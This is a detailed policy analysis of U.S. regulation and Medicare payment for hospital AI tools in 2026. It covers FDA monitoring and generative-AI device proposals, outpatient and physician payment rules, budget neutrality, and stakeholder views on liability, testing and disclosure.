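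Some researchers and officials want hospitals to do more of the monitoring. Alexey Youssef and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2023 that each site should test a model repeatedly on its own patients, because success at one outside hospital is weak evidence that the model will work at the next. FDA officials, including then-commissioner Robert Califf, similarly called for recurrent local monitoring after sale to be central to the development of health AI in *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025).

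Local testing can find problems that don't show up in a manufacturer's national average. But hospitals with few patients need help from others. AMIA's *Washington Download* (2025) describes one way to provide it, in which institutions share data so that combined results can be reported. The American College of Radiology already runs a registry that compares AI results with radiologists' reports at participating sites. The Paragon Health Institute, a policy group that favors limited regulation, also supports shared surveillance but warns that hospitals and manufacturers won't join unless taking part is inexpensive and they have a reason to do it. The institute would focus on devices that are both unpredictable and risky.

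Manufacturers, hospitals and the FDA could reasonably divide the work according to the information each holds. Manufacturers could write the test, build a tool that collects results automatically, and pay for the analysis. Hospitals would provide confirmed diagnoses and report changes such as a new scanner. The FDA could then require the manufacturer to investigate when pooled results fell below a set level. Small hospitals would contribute data without having to employ a statistician.

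### The FDA's paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. These devices can accept almost any question and may answer the same question differently each time. They might also run on a general-purpose model that another company owns and updates. The FDA says on its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page that the paper is not guidance, does not change policy and does not settle whether the agency has the legal power to adopt its ideas.

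Few medical devices use generative AI in a regulated way so far. MedTech Dive reported in September that none on the market did. The consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), cites a counterexample, an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics says the product uses a language model for conversation and a fixed protocol for medical decisions, which may explain the disagreement.

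The FDA is considering a risk scale that measures both how independently the software acts, from giving general information to treating a patient without supervision, and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low, while advice about whether chest pain needs emergency care would rank high, even though the software only provides words. The FDA would look at the substance of the advice, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower a device's rating.

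The FDA might assess these devices before sale in somewhat the way doctors are assessed. A device would first be given standard tests of its knowledge, safety and communication, and then be tested on real cases. In "shadow deployment", for example, it would run in a working clinic without staff seeing its answers.

The most important idea for hospitals is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterward. The Arnold & Porter advisory *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes several possible forms of monitoring. A developer could periodically repeat its pre-sale tests, which would reveal changes in the model but not in the patients. Clinicians could review samples of real conversations, which would catch more kinds of error but cost more. Software could also watch for signs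 of drift.

| Subject | What applies now | What the FDA is only discussing |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before sale | The existing clearance and approval standards | Doctor-style testing; more uncertainty in return for monitoring |
| Checks after sale | Complaints, adverse event reports and corrections, with extra duties for some devices | Repeated tests, clinician review of samples, and drift monitoring |
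| Updates | A new submission for significant changes, unless an authorized plan covers them | Which changes to generative devices should need FDA authorization |
| Models from other companies | The device's manufacturer is responsible for the finished product | A voluntary, confidential file in which the model's developer gives the FDA information |

Innolitics, which sells services to device companies, strongly favors the trade because a study before sale covers one version of a product, while monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. Companies could also delay some costs until they had revenue. Lenz is more skeptical that the FDA will make the trade. The agency has said that data collected after sale could fill gaps in the evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to allow this. She also thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority.

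If the FDA required less of devices before sale but lacked the power to enforce monitoring afterward, patients would face more uncertainty and hospitals would have to discover the failures themselves. The agency could avoid this by authorizing such devices only under conditions it can already enforce, as it did with DermaSensor.

### The AHA's reply in October 2026

The AHA sent the FDA its recommendations on October 19, the last day for comments, according to *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026). Besides the monitoring standards the AHA had requested in February, the FDA also asked about testing before sale, models from other companies, and agents that carry out several steps by themselves.

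The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* (RAPS). Provider groups wanted technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The AHA had argued for vendor responsibility in December, before the FDA published its paper.

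Generative AI complicates that argument because "the developer" may be two companies. If a firm builds a triage device on another company's language model, that company could change the model overnight, and the device maker might not know what had changed. The hospital would know even less. The FDA currently says the device maker must evaluate the finished product. To do that, the device maker would need a contract that gives it notice of changes or lets it keep using the old version. The voluntary file might help the FDA review the model, but it wouldn't by itself oblige the model's owner to warn anyone about changes.

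The AHA's preference for existing frameworks is also harder to apply here. In August, before the paper came out, the AHA encouraged the FDA to keep updating its guidance for generative AI and other new applications. This fits the AHA's February advice to start from existing rules, but the FDA is now asking whether those rules are enough.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the framework's two-dimensional risk scale but said the framework should not cover software outside the legal definition of a device. The AHA had made a similar request about decision support in December. A chatbot may come to meet that definition during a single conversation, by starting with general facts about a drug and ending with advice to stop taking it. The FDA is considering how to assess such conversations as a whole, but Covington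 notes that the agency's paper doesn't explain which generative tools count as devices.

An HHS spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the comments would inform future guidance, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI-enabled devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. Until there is a formal policy, a hospital that buys a generative device will have to negotiate for monitoring data and notice of model changes in its contract.

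## Medicare payment for AI tools

A hospital that negotiates for monitoring data has to pay for staff to use the data as well as for the AI tool's license. The AHA wants Medicare to cover more of these costs without cutting payments for other care. Medicare has no general payment for AI, and the amount a hospital receives for using a tool depends largely on where it treats the patient.

### One heart scan, three settings

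A patient with chest pain might have a CT scan of the arteries that supply the heart. The hospital can send the images to a company such as HeartFlow or Cleerly, whose software measures the plaque in the artery walls. A cardiologist then uses the results to help decide whether the patient needs medication or more tests.

For outpatients, the hospital bills Medicare for the analysis under code 75577. The American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025) gives the 2026 rate as $950.50. The patient generally owes 20 percent of that, about $190, unless other insurance pays it. The hospital then pays the software company's fee. Medicare's regional contractors decide who qualifies, and they generally limit coverage to patients who have symptoms and whose scans show some, but not severe, narrowing of the arteries.

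If the hospital admits the same patient, it normally receives nothing extra for the analysis. In a doctor's office, a third formula applies.

| Setting | How Medicare pays | How the formula treats AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inpatient stay | One payment for the whole stay, based on diagnosis and treatment | No separate payment, unless the tool qualifies for a temporary add-on |
| Hospital outpatient visit | A set rate for each service or package of services | A separate rate for some software; the rest is part of the payment for a scan or visit |
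| Physician services | A fee based on the doctor's work, practice expenses and malpractice insurance | Software licenses usually count as general overhead |

### Inpatient add-ons

The single inpatient payment already gives hospitals a financial reason to buy some AI tools. Suppose a tool costs a hospital $50 per patient and saves $400 of nursing time by shortening the stay. Medicare pays the same amount as before, so the hospital keeps the $350 difference. The hospital has much less reason to buy a tool whose benefits come after the patient goes home.

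Medicare can pay an add-on for new and expensive technology for two or three years. The add-on is generally 65 percent of either the technology's cost or the amount by which the cost of the stay exceeds the normal payment, whichever is less. In 2020, CMS approved an add-on of up to $1,040 for Viz.ai's stroke software, which alerts specialists when a scan suggests a blocked artery in the brain.

Viz.ai charged each hospital a subscription of about $25,000 a year, and CMS had to convert that into a cost per patient. The $1,040 limit per patient corresponds to a cost of $1,600, which works out to about 16 patients a year for each subscription. A hospital with 50 eligible patients could have received up to $52,000, about twice the subscription price, while a hospital with five could have recovered only about a fifth of it.

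CMS still has no settled method for calculating the cost per case of subscription products. According to the *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*, which covers the inpatient payment rule for fiscal 2027, the agency asked how to calculate it and whether to update it each year with new subscriber numbers. One of that year's applicants was Aidoc, whose AI software sorts body CT scans by urgency.

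CMS is also making the add-on harder to get. Some technologies had to prove only that they were costly, because CMS accepted a special FDA pathway in place of evidence that they were new and substantially improved care (HFMA, 2026). The inpatient rule ends this alternative, starting with applications for 2028 (ACC, *CMS Releases 2027 IPPS Final Rule*, 2026). Companies that relied on it will have to show CMS that their products help patients. That is a reasonable condition for extra public money, though small developers may struggle to pay for the studies.

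### Outpatient rates for software

The $950.50 rate for plaque analysis is the midpoint of the $901 to $1,000 cost range for its temporary "new technology" group. CMS can put a new service in such a group when it lacks good data on what the service costs. Once hospitals have submitted enough claims, CMS can move the service to a permanent group with a rate based on their reported costs.

Medicare pays more than two and a half times as much for the software analysis as for the heart scan. The American College of Radiology (ACR) lists a 2026 rate of $356.43 for the payment group that includes the scan. The analysis may spare some patients an invasive test, so it isn't necessarily overpriced. But its rate reflects an estimate of cost and doesn't measure the benefit to patients.

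Medicare doesn't pay separately for most hospital AI, such as sepsis alerts or software that drafts visit notes. It usually treats software that moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list as part of the scan.

### Why software fits poorly into physician fees

Medicare assigns points to each physician service for the doctor's work, practice expenses and malpractice insurance. It adjusts the points for local costs and multiplies them by a dollar amount called the conversion factor.

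Direct practice expenses, such as a nurse's time or a disposable needle, belong to a particular service. Indirect expenses, such as rent, support the whole practice. CMS has generally counted software licenses as indirect. As a result, a $50 needle raises the fee for the procedure that uses it, but a $50 charge for running an algorithm usually doesn't.

CMS has made exceptions by basing payment on the prices of other services. When it set a national rate for AI that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, it used the practice costs of modifying a contact lens. This gave doctors a predictable fee, but the cost of modifying a lens has little to do with that of building and running an algorithm.

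### The costs on the AHA's list

In both of its proposed payment rules for 2026, CMS asked how it should pay for what it then called "software as a service". The AHA responded in its comments on the outpatient rule (AHA, 2025) and on physician fees (AHA, 2025). According to a summary by Awesome Capital (2026), the AHA's February letter cited the costs of clinical validation time, maintenance, cybersecurity insurance, software and data storage.

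The AHA is right that Medicare's payment formulas handle the costs of AI tools badly, but the formulas do count some of them. Hospitals report their overhead to Medicare, and CMS uses the reports to set outpatient rates relative to one another. Some spending on AI therefore enters the rates after a delay, spread over many services. However, Medicare's yearly payment increases follow the prices of a fixed list of hospital inputs, so a new kind of expense may have little effect on them until CMS revises the list.

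A hospital with electronic records needs cybersecurity insurance even without AI, so only the extra premium for using AI belongs in the calculation. Clinical validation is a cost of using AI, because doctors have to spend time comparing a tool's output with patients' diagnoses and the hospital can't bill anyone for that time.

Many of these costs don't depend on how many patients a hospital has. Suppose a hospital pays $60,000 a year for a license and $40,000 for storage, maintenance and validation. The tool then costs $50 per scan if the hospital does 2,000 scans a year, but $500 per scan if it does only 200. A national rate of $100 per scan would give the busier hospital a $100,000 annual surplus and the smaller one an $80,000 loss.

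Higher rates are therefore a poor way to help the rural hospitals that the AHA told the FDA were short of staff. A grant for validation, or a shared service that tests tools for many small hospitals, would deal with the fixed cost directly. CMS could also ask a sample of hospitals to record what they spend on each tool, which would show whether the missing amount is large enough to justify changing the formulas.

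### Why new AI payments can lower other rates

Budget neutrality requires certain changes in Medicare's rates to leave total expected spending the same. For example, if Medicare spends $100 million on a set of services and adds an AI service that it expects to cost $2 million, it has to reduce expected spending on the original services to $98 million.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Existing services | $100 million | $98 million |
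| New AI service | $0 | $2 million |
| Total | $100 million | $100 million |

Medicare has to cut every existing rate by 2 percent, so a visit that paid $100 now pays $98. A hospital that uses the AI service may still earn more overall, but one that doesn't use it loses money. Small hospitals are less likely to have the new tools, so they could help pay for AI at large academic centers.

In 2024, CMS cut physician rates by about 2 percent, mostly to offset the expected cost of a new extra Medicare payment for certain complex office visits. The American Medical Association later objected that doctors were billing for the extra payment much less often than CMS had predicted. Likewise, if CMS overestimates how quickly doctors will adopt an AI service, it could cut payments for other services by more than Medicare spends on the new one.

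Budget neutrality can also raise rates. For 2026, CMS lowered the work values of many procedures and tests by 2.5 percent, reasoning that doctors become more efficient over time. *CMS Releases CY 2026 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule* (Franco and Crossan, 2025) reports a budget neutrality adjustment of 0.49 percent, which increased physician rates. Most of the savings from the assumed efficiency therefore went to other physician services rather than to Medicare.

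One AI service would usually have a small effect on the rates paid for other outpatient services. According to the ACR, the outpatient system pays about $101 billion a year, so a new service costing $100 million would lower those rates by about 0.1 percent. A hospital with $50 million in Medicare outpatient revenue would lose about $50,000. Dozens of such services would cause much larger losses.

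The rule restricts changes in rates but not growth in the number of services, so Medicare's spending rises if hospitals order far more plaque analyses than CMS expected.

### What it would take to meet the AHA's condition

The statutes for outpatient and physician payment require budget neutrality, so CMS can't exempt AI on its own. Congress would have to provide an exemption or new money. It has done this for inpatient add-on payments, which by law don't reduce other inpatient rates. Medicare's payments for new medical technology of all kinds will rise by $779 million in fiscal 2027, according to ACDIS's *FY 2027 IPPS final rule released, increasing Medicare rates by 2.3%*.

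The AHA's condition would protect hospitals that can't yet use AI, which is a good argument for it. It would also raise Medicare's total spending whenever Medicare begins paying for a tool, even one that replaces a more expensive service. If software let a hospital do fewer invasive heart tests, for example, Medicare could reasonably pay for the software out of the savings on those tests. Congress could limit an exemption to the first few years, while CMS finds out whether a tool replaces other care or adds to it.

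### Whether AI should need extra payment

HHS was skeptical of adding new fees when it requested comments. In the Federal Register notice, it blamed fee-for-service payment for "massive spending bubbles" on items whose value doesn't justify the cost. HHS wanted payment changes that would give insurers a reason to offer high-value AI and make AI developers compete. It also asked what published research says about AI's costs, benefits and "transfers", meaning money that moves from one group to another without creating savings.

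A separate fee for each use of an algorithm could easily produce the kind of bubble HHS described. Ravi Parikh and Lorens Helmchen warned in *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine* (2022) that paying per use could encourage overuse, since running software on another patient costs very little. They suggested rewarding better outcomes and limiting how long special payments last.

The case for a new fee is weakest for tools that save labor. Suppose a note-drafting program costs $3,000 a year for each doctor, and Medicare and other insurers pay an average of $100 for a visit. A doctor could cover that cost by using the saved time for 30 more visits a year, fewer than one a week. If the tool saves too little time for that, and too little of the doctor's energy to be worth the price, Medicare has little reason to pay for it.

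The argument is weaker when the benefit goes to someone other than the hospital that pays for the tool. A plaque analysis that leads to treatment and prevents a heart attack five years later helps the patient and saves Medicare money, but the hospital that paid for it gets none of the savings and may lose the revenue from an admission. In that case, a separate payment or a reward for preventing heart attacks makes sense if there is good evidence that the analysis changes patient outcomes.

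Medicare already lets hospitals and doctors share in savings through accountable care organizations, in which they take joint responsibility for the cost and quality of a group of patients' care. CMS reports that 75 percent of the 476 organizations in its main program earned a share of savings in 2024, totaling $4.1 billion, and that Medicare saved about $2.5 billion after those payments. An organization that used AI to prevent admissions could pay for the software from its share. But the savings estimate compares actual with projected spending and doesn't show how much AI contributed.

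### Whether hospital AI saves money

The largest estimates of savings are projections. Nikhil Sahni and colleagues estimated in *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending* (2023) that wider use of existing AI could save 5 to 10 percent of US health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year. They based this on what particular uses of AI might achieve. Hospitals would have to turn any time AI saves into lower costs, and insurers would save money only if prices or the amount of care fell.

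Trials of individual tools have found smaller benefits. In *FORECAST*, a British trial that Nick Curzen and colleagues published in 2021, 1,400 patients with chest pain received either usual care or a heart scan with HeartFlow's blood flow software available. The software estimates how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow, which is a different service from plaque analysis. The group with access to it had 22 percent fewer invasive angiograms, in which a doctor threads a tube into the heart's arteries. That benefits patients, but total heart care costs did not differ significantly between the groups. The cost result could be different in Medicare because American prices are higher than British ones.

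Note-drafting software has also helped staff more clearly than it has reduced spending. Paul Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians at UCLA to use one of two tools or neither. They reported in 2025 that one tool cut the time spent on notes by nearly 10 percent compared with the control group, while the other made no significant difference. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, concluded the same year that these tools appeared to reduce burnout but that their financial effect was still unclear. The tools have improved quickly, so newer versions may save more time.

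The tools can also increase billing. Riverside Health, a health system in Virginia, reported that its physicians' billable work units rose by 11 percent after it adopted note-drafting software. Doctors may have seen more patients, recorded work they had previously forgotten to bill for, or billed for more complex visits than they provided. The first two are legitimate, but all three raise what insurers pay. The dispute between hospitals and Blue Cross plans over AI-assisted coding is about which of these explains the higher billing.

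The evidence supports buying some AI tools because they help patients or clinicians, and some hospitals will earn back the cost. The evidence gives HHS much less reason to expect that faster adoption by itself will lower health care costs. A useful study would track total spending per patient at hospitals before and after they adopt a tool, and over the same period at similar hospitals that don't. A hospital's own accounts aren't enough, because extra billing appears in them as a financial gain.

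### The 2027 outpatient rule

In July 2026, CMS proposed its first broad payment policy for software in outpatient care. Reed Smith explains that the agency would rename the category "Software as a Medical Service" (SaMS) and use it for software that supports clinical decisions through algorithmic analysis. A program that schedules appointments would not qualify.

According to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog on Medicare policy, CMS would designate 36 billing codes as SaMS and move 21 of them from permanent payment groups to new technology groups with rates close to those of 2026. Plaque analysis was already in a new technology group. The blog calls the arrangement "a structured holding pen" because CMS has not yet chosen a long-term method.

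The SaMS label would not guarantee payment. MedDeviceGuide points out that CMS proposed to keep the existing status of other codes on the list, including some that Medicare bundles into the payment for another service and some that it doesn't pay for. The proposal would mostly stabilize rates for software that already has its own payment, and would do little to cover the validation and maintenance costs that the AHA lists.

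On August 28, the AHA (2026) sent CMS its comments on the whole outpatient proposal, of which software was a small part. CMS issued the final rule in early November. It had proposed a general rate increase of 2.4 percent, according to Ropes & Gray's *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules* (2026), but finalized a smaller one. Muoio (2026), in *CMS’ final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B*, reports that CMS moderated the policies hospitals opposed but kept them largely intact.

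Those policies involve far more money than AI does. *Medicare will cut billions from 340B, expand site-neutral payments in 2027* (Halleman, 2026) reports that the rule will cut billions of dollars from payments for drugs that hospitals buy at a discount through the 340B program. The rule will also bring some hospital payments closer to what Medicare pays elsewhere for the same service. That principle could later affect AI rates, because a company's software does the same analysis whether the patient is scanned at a hospital or in a doctor's office.

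### The 2027 physician rule

CMS finalized its 2027 physician fee schedule on November 4. The standard conversion factor will fall by 2.31 percent, from $33.40 to $32.63 (Kent, *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*). Much of the decline comes from the end of a one-year 2.5 percent increase. *CMS finalizes steeper Medicare physician pay cuts for 2027* (Landi, 2026) reports that the cuts are deeper than those CMS proposed in July. Doctors have more reason to oppose further cuts to pay for AI when rates are already falling.

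In July, CMS also proposed moving laboratory services that consist only of an algorithm from Medicare's laboratory fee schedule to its physician fee schedule, according to McDermott+'s *CY 2027 Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) proposed rule takeaways*. This would matter for the AHA's condition because new physician services, unlike new laboratory tests, can require cuts to other rates on the same schedule. Patients would also generally owe 20 percent of the fee, while they owe nothing for most Medicare laboratory tests.

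The final rules' code tables list the status of each software service. The July proposals are not a reliable guide to what a hospital or laboratory can bill in January. CMS changed other parts of the physician proposal considerably. For example, it had proposed a 50 percent payment cut for the cheaper service when a patient has an office visit and a minor procedure on the same day, but it settled on 20 percent.

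CMS also delayed its restrictions on remote patient monitoring, in which a blood pressure cuff or other device sends a patient's readings to a care team. Many practices hire outside companies to watch the readings, often with software that flags worrying ones. According to *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years* (Vaidya, 2026), Medicare will stop paying for these companies' services in 2029, two years later than planned. Hospitals that depend on them have until then to build their own monitoring teams or find another way to pay for them.

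### Paying for results in the ACCESS model

CMS began testing a different approach in July 2026 with a ten-year program called ACCESS. It pays organizations to manage common chronic conditions, including high blood pressure, diabetes, chronic pain and depression, with the help of technology. The organizations can use apps, wearable devices, remote visits and AI, but Medicare doesn't pay them for each use.

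A participant receives a recurring payment for each patient, and the full amount depends on how many of its patients meet health targets, such as lower blood pressure. CMS can reduce the payment if patients get overlapping care elsewhere. An organization that uses AI to answer routine questions can keep what it saves on staff, as long as its patients do well enough, but it has to pay for the software, storage and validation itself.

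ACCESS is close to what HHS sought in its request and partly meets the AHA's condition. The law that lets CMS test new payment models doesn't require each test to be budget neutral at the start, so CMS can pay participants without cutting other fees. To expand a model nationally, CMS must show that the expansion would not increase spending or reduce the quality of care.

The approach suits conditions that a clinic can measure cheaply and often. It would be harder to use for a stroke detector, because a hospital may treat only a few patients a year whose outcome depends on a faster alert, so chance would have a large effect on the hospital's results. ACCESS also doesn't pay hospitals to check sepsis alerts or monitor the software that reads their scans. For now, hospitals must fund most of that work from general revenue.

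## What other groups asked for and what HHS said it heard

Other groups joined hospitals in telling HHS that they struggle to pay for AI and for the work of checking it. The department received hundreds of comments, Healthcare Dive reported, and groups for medical schools, doctors' practices, nursing homes and device makers all brought up payment. They differed more over whether AI needs new rules and who should pay when a tool harms a patient.

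### New rules or existing ones

The Federation of American Hospitals (2026), which represents investor-owned hospitals, took the position closest to the AHA's. It wanted HHS to rely on HIPAA for clinical AI data and to publish nonbinding guidance on tools that aren't medical devices. It also said that under today's rules, hospitals don't always know when an AI function inside a records system becomes a device, how retraining a model affects its legal status, or who is accountable when a vendor builds a tool and the hospital configures it. The FDA could answer the questions about devices and retraining in guidance, which supports the AHA's view that agencies should clarify existing rules before writing new ones.

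The federation also wanted HIPAA-covered organizations exempted from any future mandates on AI transparency, disclosure and opt-outs. HIPAA doesn't require a hospital to tell patients that it used AI in their care, so a rule requiring this would not duplicate HIPAA, and the exemption would spare hospitals a new duty.

The AAMC (2026), the medical colleges' association, agreed with the AHA that differing state laws are a burden. The AHA argues that federal frameworks already cover much of health care AI, but the AAMC wrote that states had begun regulating it because no federal framework existed. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026), a Washington think tank, also saw no clear, integrated federal oversight. If the AAMC is right, overriding state AI laws without a federal replacement would leave some uses of AI with no specific rule.

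LeadingAge (2026), which represents more than 5,400 nonprofit aging services providers and similar organizations, said the lack of federal standards was a barrier to adopting AI. Nursing homes are so heavily regulated that uncertainty about the rules can discourage them from using even software that helps with notes. LeadingAge wanted HHS to set standards on bias, data quality, human oversight and appeals, and to amend providers' regulations to expressly permit appropriate uses of AI. But for tools that aren't medical devices, it preferred guidance to "new layers of regulation."

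LeadingAge's argument complicates the department's hope that lighter regulation will speed adoption, since clear rules can also make cautious buyers more willing to buy. Besides regulation, many of its members face a shortage of the digital data that AI tools need. Federal programs that paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records left out nursing homes.

Several groups shared the AHA's preference for matching oversight to risk. AMIA (2026), the medical informatics association, proposed light oversight for workflow tools, validation and monitoring for moderate-risk tools, and extensive testing before and after deployment for high-risk tools. The MGMA (2026), which represents managers of medical practices, also wanted oversight in proportion to risk. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), an independent federal office that speaks for small businesses, held a roundtable with more than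 70 participants and passed on their request for clearer national standards.

The AHA wanted to remove more existing regulation than the federation, the AAMC, LeadingAge, AMIA, the MGMA or the Office of Advocacy did. HHS had invited commenters to cite the regulations it should change, but none of these six groups cited one in its letter. None of them asked HHS to withdraw the health data security proposal or urged Congress to remove what remains of the addiction-records rules. The AAMC had signed the December coalition letter against the security proposal, so its silence on the proposal in February doesn't mean it disagreed with the AHA.

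### Who is liable when AI errs

Malpractice law is mostly state law. A patient generally has to prove that a clinician or hospital failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused an injury. Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence and can also be liable for carelessly choosing or maintaining equipment.

The patient may also be able to sue the developer for selling a defective product or failing to warn about its limits, but courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. Federal law blocks many such claims over devices that went through premarket approval, but generally not over those that went through the 510(k) process, as most AI-enabled devices have.

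Participants in the SBA Office of Advocacy roundtable asked who is liable when a manufacturer changes an algorithm without telling clinicians. Suppose a company updates software that looks for bleeding on brain scans. A week later the software misses a small bleed, the radiologist misses it too, and the patient dies. The radiologist may have trusted the software too much, the hospital may have failed to test the new version, or the company may have released a bad update. The family may need the company's internal test results to find out which of these happened.

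The AAMC argued that negligence law is poorly suited to AI. Negligence law depends on identifying a party at fault, but several parties shape an AI tool's output, and some tools continue to learn after deployment. Courts have decided too few cases for hospitals to predict their own risk. The AAMC suggested that states distribute fault among developers, health records companies and providers, "as is done in aviation when automation fails."

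Most states already let juries divide fault among defendants in at least some cases, so a new formula would solve only part of the problem. Aviation also has flight recorders and a federal agency that investigates crashes, which make it easier to find out what went wrong. A hospital could keep a similar record of which software version ran, what data it received, what it recommended, and what the clinician saw and did. Without one, a jury would have little basis for dividing the blame between the radiologist and the company.

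The MGMA wanted to protect practices from liability for technology others developed. That is fair when a defect was hidden, but less so when a practice ignored a warning or used a tool on patients it wasn't designed for. The Federation of American Hospitals accepted more responsibility. It wrote that providers are responsible for the care they give, while developers must be accountable for the safety of their commercial products and truthful in marketing them.

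The federation also said hospitals shouldn't have to meet developers' obligations for tools they build for their own use and don't sell. This exemption is hard to justify for a tool that affects treatment. A patient harmed by such a tool might have no outside developer to sue, and the hospital would know more about its design than anyone else.

The federation insisted that clinicians remain the final decision-makers. That lets a vendor argue that the doctor should have caught the error. AMIA warned that relying on opaque tools may shift liability to clinicians who know little about how the tools work. The Society for Cardiovascular Angiography and Interventions, which represents heart specialists, wrote in comments quoted by Healthcare Innovation that medicine holds the licensed clinician responsible, even though that clinician may have had no part in designing, validating or choosing the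 tool.

The Office of Advocacy proposed a "safe harbor," or legal protection, for health systems whose AI tools meet recognized national standards for validation, documentation and governance. This would help small clinics by making clear what they had to do. But a patient injured by a compliant tool could go uncompensated if the developer also escaped liability. States could limit this risk by treating compliance as evidence of reasonable care and leaving claims against developers intact. Either version would need an agreed national standard, which most of these tools lack.

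The Alliance of Community Health Plans, an insurer group, also wanted a safe harbor, but for payments. Its proposal would stop insurers and government programs from demanding money back when someone had used AI in good faith and followed federal guidance. Other insurers would surely oppose a broad version, which could let a hospital keep overpayments caused by software that suggested the wrong billing codes.

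Contracts can matter as much as malpractice law in determining who pays for an injury. LeadingAge warned that vendors' contracts may push too much risk onto providers, especially nonprofits with few lawyers. Suppose a contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees, or $60,000, and a court orders a nursing home to pay $2 million for an injury that the software helped cause. The nursing home could recover at most 3 percent of that under the contract. LeadingAge wanted HHS to promote fairer model contract terms, which it could do without new legislation.

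| Proposal | Who supported it | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Divide fault among developers, records companies and providers | AAMC | States and courts |
| Protect providers whose tools meet national standards | SBA Office of Advocacy | Congress or states |
| Protect practices from liability for outside technology | MGMA | Congress or states |
| Publish model contract terms | LeadingAge and Federation of American Hospitals | HHS |
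| Support standards for developer transparency and monitoring | AHA | HHS, partly under existing powers |

The AHA's complaint about liability was typical, but the transparency and monitoring standards it requested were a more modest remedy than the safe harbor or the change to state law that the AAMC sought. Better information would help a hospital prevent some injuries and identify who caused others, but it wouldn't determine who has to pay for them.

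### Who tests the tools

Many medical practices are poorly prepared to test AI themselves. In a January 2026 MGMA poll of 328 practice leaders, 20 percent had formal AI policies or governance structures, 22 percent were developing them, and 56 percent had none and were not developing any. In a 2025 poll, 39 percent of practices using AI said it had reduced staff workload, while 44 percent said it had not. These were quick polls of people who chose to answer, so the results are only a rough picture. Even teaching hospitals, which have far more expertise, told the AAMC that they have trouble measuring how well tools perform relative to their cost.

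The Federation of American Hospitals proposed one of the more detailed plans. Developers and hospitals would test tools at several sites before deployment, independent laboratories would produce comparable results, and monitoring would continue while the tools were in use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, could develop the benchmarks. The federation wanted HHS to support this work with grants and pilot programs and to build on existing private accreditation.

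This plan covered clinical AI generally, whereas the AHA wanted monitoring standards for AI-enabled devices but not for decision support.

Participants in the SBA Office of Advocacy roundtable wanted HHS to provide model datasets that small practices could use to test diagnostic tools. They also suggested using Patient Safety Organizations, which collect reports of medical errors under a 2005 law that keeps much of the material confidential. Confidentiality might encourage hospitals to report AI failures more openly, and an organization with reports from many hospitals could notice a pattern. But confidentiality could also make it harder for an injured patient to learn what the hospital knew.

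LeadingAge proposed that AI outputs be accurate at least 95 percent of the time. A single threshold can be misleading. If 2 of every 100 patients have a disease, software that never detects the disease would pass with 98 percent accuracy because it is right about the other 98 patients. For a tool that drafts medication lists, 95 percent accuracy could mean one wrong entry in 20. HHS would have to set separate measures for different uses and count missed cases separately from false alarms.

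In *Comments on AI RFI* (2026), the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network, a patient advocacy group, offered a better starting point by asking HHS agencies to require evidence of safety and efficacy before deployment, including validation in a tool's intended patients. Such validation matters because, according to roundtable participants, available diagnostic models learn mainly from data on adults aged 20 to 40 and so are less reliable for children and older people. The Office of Advocacy gave no source for that claim, and it probably doesn't hold for every tool, but a nursing home should ask about it.

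The AAMC wanted HHS to fund research on how to monitor AI tools over time. It cited a 2022 study that found 91 percent of models degraded. The study used data from several industries, including finance and weather, so the figure isn't a failure rate for clinical AI.

### What developers, insurers and hospitals should disclose

The AHA's main disclosure requests concern what developers and insurers tell hospitals. The MGMA made similar requests for medical practices. It urged HHS to keep comparable transparency requirements if ONC removed the model card, and warned that practices could otherwise face more liability and more work evaluating tools. AMIA asked for broader disclosure, including where training data came from and whether companies make money from patients' data.

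The Alliance of Community Health Plans, an insurer group, was surprisingly supportive of the AHA's position on rules for insurers. According to Healthcare Innovation, the alliance recommended human review of adverse decisions, explanations for patients and providers, and monitoring for bias and errors. Because insurers have little reason to exaggerate the need for such rules, the alliance's support is better evidence that the rules are workable than the AHA's own support.

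LeadingAge wanted patients to learn why an insurer had denied care, what data had led to the denial and how to appeal. It was less clear about what AI may do, asking in one place for a ban on using AI to deny medically necessary care and elsewhere accepting AI-informed decisions if a qualified professional reviewed them. It also suggested that CMS use AI to check whether Medicare Advantage plans follow Medicare's coverage rules. This could help the agency choose which denials to audit.

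Groups disagreed more about what hospitals should tell patients. The cancer network wanted meaningful disclosure of AI use when appropriate. AMIA reported that patients worry about AI being used without their knowledge or consent. The Federation of American Hospitals supported general transparency but opposed letting individuals opt out of AI built into care. Hospitals would have to create a separate manual process for any patient who refused, for example, software that warns doctors about dangerous drug combinations as they write prescriptions.

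That argument is convincing for drug warnings, which a patient would rarely have reason to refuse. It is much weaker for software that drafts notes from a recording of the visit, because the doctor can turn it off and type the notes. HHS could distinguish the two by asking whether a patient's refusal would make care less safe.

### The June 25 webinar

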